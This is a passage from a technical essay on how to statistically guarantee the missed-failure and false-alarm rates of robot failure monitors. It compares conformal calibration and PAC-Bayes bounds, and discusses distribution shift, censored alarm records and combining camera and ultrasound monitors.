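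| Threshold | False-alarm guarantee | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | 41% | 13% |
| Band that changes during the run | yes | 28% | 16% |
| Separate limit at each moment | no | 9% | 35% |

The threshold that caught the most failures has no guarantee. The two with a guarantee had false-alarm rates above even the loosest limit, 10 percent. One likely reason is that the tests included altered objects and positions, while the guarantee covers only familiar conditions. Ten successful runs also can't support a limit below 1 in 11, by the earlier ranking argument.

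*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) also calibrates on successful demonstrations. Its monitor tracks the objects on the table and compares their movements with the demonstrations. One of its two scores comes from a network that predicts where the objects will go next. With this score, the monitor caught 82 percent of the failing time steps when the robot sorted waste, with false alarms on 20 percent of the other steps, and 84 percent when it set a table, with false alarms on 8 percent. Rolland and colleagues call their false-alarm limit approximate. Their main comparison of calibrated monitors averages over false-alarm limits of 80 to 95 percent, which would allow a false alarm in most successful runs.

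Even designers who have failed runs don't always use them to set the threshold. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on failed and successful runs, then calibrated it on successful ones only. For one robot model on unfamiliar tasks, they report a balanced accuracy of 0.834. The missed-failure and false-alarm rates therefore add up to 33 percent, so the monitor could have missed anything from none of the failures to a third of them. Holding back some failed runs for calibration would have allowed a conformal limit on misses as well.

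The main reason for calibrating on successes is that failures are hard to collect. Römer and colleagues note that causing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many kinds to label in advance. Ahmed and colleagues found another obstacle in tests on a real robot arm. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14 percent of its frames showed the failure.

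Recall is often measured on very few failures because successes are much easier to collect. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. Their best monitor caught 95.1 percent of failures on average over 32 random choices of calibration runs, but the same nine failed runs were used every time. If a monitor catches eight of nine failures, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on its missed-failure rate is 43 percent.

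### PAC-Bayes bounds on both error rates

Farid and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds with high confidence for a predictor trained on one particular dataset. They used PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The method produces a probability distribution over a neural network's weights, instead of a single network, in three steps.

1. Train an initial distribution on one set of simulated environments.
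2. Adjust it on a separate set of *N* environments.
3. Calculate the bound from the error on the second set and from how far the distribution moved.

With probability at least 1 − *d* over the choice of the second set,

true error ≤ training error + √((*D* + ln(2√*N* ÷ *d*)) ÷ 2*N*).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adjusted distribution is from the initial one. Overfitting the training data requires a large adjustment, which makes *D* large and the bound weak. Each run counts as one data point, so correlation between frames within a run doesn't matter.

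The error here is the share of all runs that the predictor gets wrong, counting both missed failures and false alarms. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 environments in each step for the drone and 5,000 for a robot arm that picks up mugs. The last column below shows the bound divided by the share of runs that fail, which would be the missed-failure rate if every error were a miss.

| Test | Runs that fail | Bound on errors | Errors in simulation | Errors on the real robot | Missed-failure rate the bound allows |
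|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, ordinary course | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 | 51% |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 | 30% |
| Arm, medium difficulty | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 | 58% |

The bounds are close to the errors measured in simulation, which is impressive for a neural network that works from images. But the predictor could meet a bound of 12.8 percent on all errors and still miss half of the crashes. Farid and colleagues therefore derived separate bounds on the missed-failure and false-alarm rates, and the rates measured in simulation were close to these bounds too. The separate bounds depend mainly on the number of examples of the rarer outcome, which for most robots is failure.

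The real arm's error rate was 13.3 percent (four errors in 30 runs), slightly above the bound of 13.0 percent. This isn't evidence against the bound, because a predictor with a true error rate of exactly 13 percent would make at least four errors in 30 runs more than half the time. The drone made too few flights to confirm its bound, since one error in 15 runs is compatible with a true error rate as high as 28 percent.

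The conformal and PAC-Bayes guarantees both average over future runs. The conformal guarantee also averages over possible training datasets, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound fails for at most a share *d* of them. The designer can make *d* very small with little effect on the bound, but very low error rates are impractical to guarantee. Even if *D* is zero, the added term is about 2 percentage points for 10,000 runs and a *d* of 5 percent. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 700 million runs.

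### When the guarantees lapse

A conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration failures and the new failure were equally likely to occur in any order. This is a weaker condition than independence. In an example from Luo and colleagues, clips from one drive are correlated with each other, but each on its own is exchangeable with calibration clips from other drives. The binomial and PAC-Bayes limits require independent cases from one unchanging source. All three guarantees can stop holding when the robot's surroundings change. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as possible causes, and acknowledge that their own data violate exchangeability.

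Sinha and colleagues' limit on missed failures, which includes a term for such changes, shows how little change a strict target can tolerate. If *M* is the number of calibration failures, the missed-failure rate is at most

*e* + 1 ÷ (*M* + 1) + the total variation distance between old and new failures.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. Suppose the delivery robot moves to a district where 1 percent of its failures happen at mirrored shopfronts, which it has never encountered. The distance is then at least 0.01, and if the monitor misses all of these failures, its missed-failure rate is at least 100 times the limit.

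Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set after a change, because about 50 failures are enough for their purposes. This assumes that conditions then stay the same for long enough. The delivery robot would need 5,000 hours to produce 50 dangerous failures, and the lowest average missed-failure rate they could support is 1 in 51.

A new perception model changes which failures occur, even on the same streets. Testers can run it on old recordings, but they can count only the failures that remain and must search the rest of the recordings for new ones. If the new model corrects 150 of 200 recorded failures, the remaining 50 can't support an upper limit on the missed-failure rate below 5.8 percent, even if the monitor catches them all. Replaying recordings also assumes that the robot would have gone to the same places with the new model, which may not be true once the model's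 outputs steer it.

Simulated and staged failures are quick to produce but may not resemble real ones. Ahmed and colleagues displaced and rotated objects in simulation until 30 percent of the attempts failed, and their monitor caught 99 percent of those failures. On a real arm that had to put a pot and a lid on a stove, their best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, so the upper limit on its missed-failure rate is 56 percent. In another real task, the robot had to stack two cups inside a third. The monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first, so its overall recall depended on how many failures of each kind occurred.

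Hardware tests can also leave out some sources of error. In Farid and colleagues' flights, a motion-capture system located the drone and the obstacles, and a computer generated the depth images from those positions. The flights therefore tested the predictor with a real drone's movements but not with a real camera's errors.

A tester can partly correct for an unrealistic mix by staging each kind of failure separately and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs on the street. If the monitor catches all 300 failures staged with different glass doors, its missed-failure rate for glass doors is probably below 1 percent. The method assumes that the staged failures resemble real ones and that the list of kinds is complete. The monitor might miss every failure of an unlisted kind, so these must make up less than 1 in 10,000 real failures. Showing that takes about 30,000 natural failures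 with no unlisted kind among them, which means another 3 million hours of operation.

### When the fallback hides the answer

When a robot stops at every alarm, its records don't show how many alarms prevented crashes, which makes them poor data for checking its monitor. Suppose a fleet records 12,000 alarms and 3 crashes without an alarm. The missed-failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 if 3,000 of the alarms prevented crashes, but about 1 in 11 if only 30 did.

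Farid and colleagues repeated their drone's stopped flights without the predictor, which assumes that a flight can start again from the same conditions. In their mug tests, they let the arm continue after an alarm, which is acceptable when the worst outcome is a hard knock against a mug. Sinha and colleagues avoided both problems by using a supervisor with access to their aircraft's true position. On a pavement, a more accurate sensor or a human reviewer could take that role, but either may miss some errors. The repeated drone flights show whether the robot would have crashed, while the supervisor shows only that the aircraft's position estimate was wrong.

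### Combining two monitors

A designer could try to avoid needing 30,000 failures by using two monitors, one based on the camera and one on ultrasound. If each catches 300 out of 300 failures, each has a missed-failure rate below about 1 percent. If their misses are independent, together they miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures.

This calculation holds only if the two monitors miss failures independently. Suppose 1 failure in 1,000 happens when wet snow covers both sensors. At least 1 failure in 1,000 then gets past both monitors, which is ten times the limit, and a test with 300 failures has a 74 percent chance of including none of the snow cases. With test results alone, the designer needs as many failures to show that joint misses are rare enough as to show that one monitor meets the same limit. The designer can reduce that number only with other evidence that nothing blinds both sensors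 at once, such as an analysis of how each one works.
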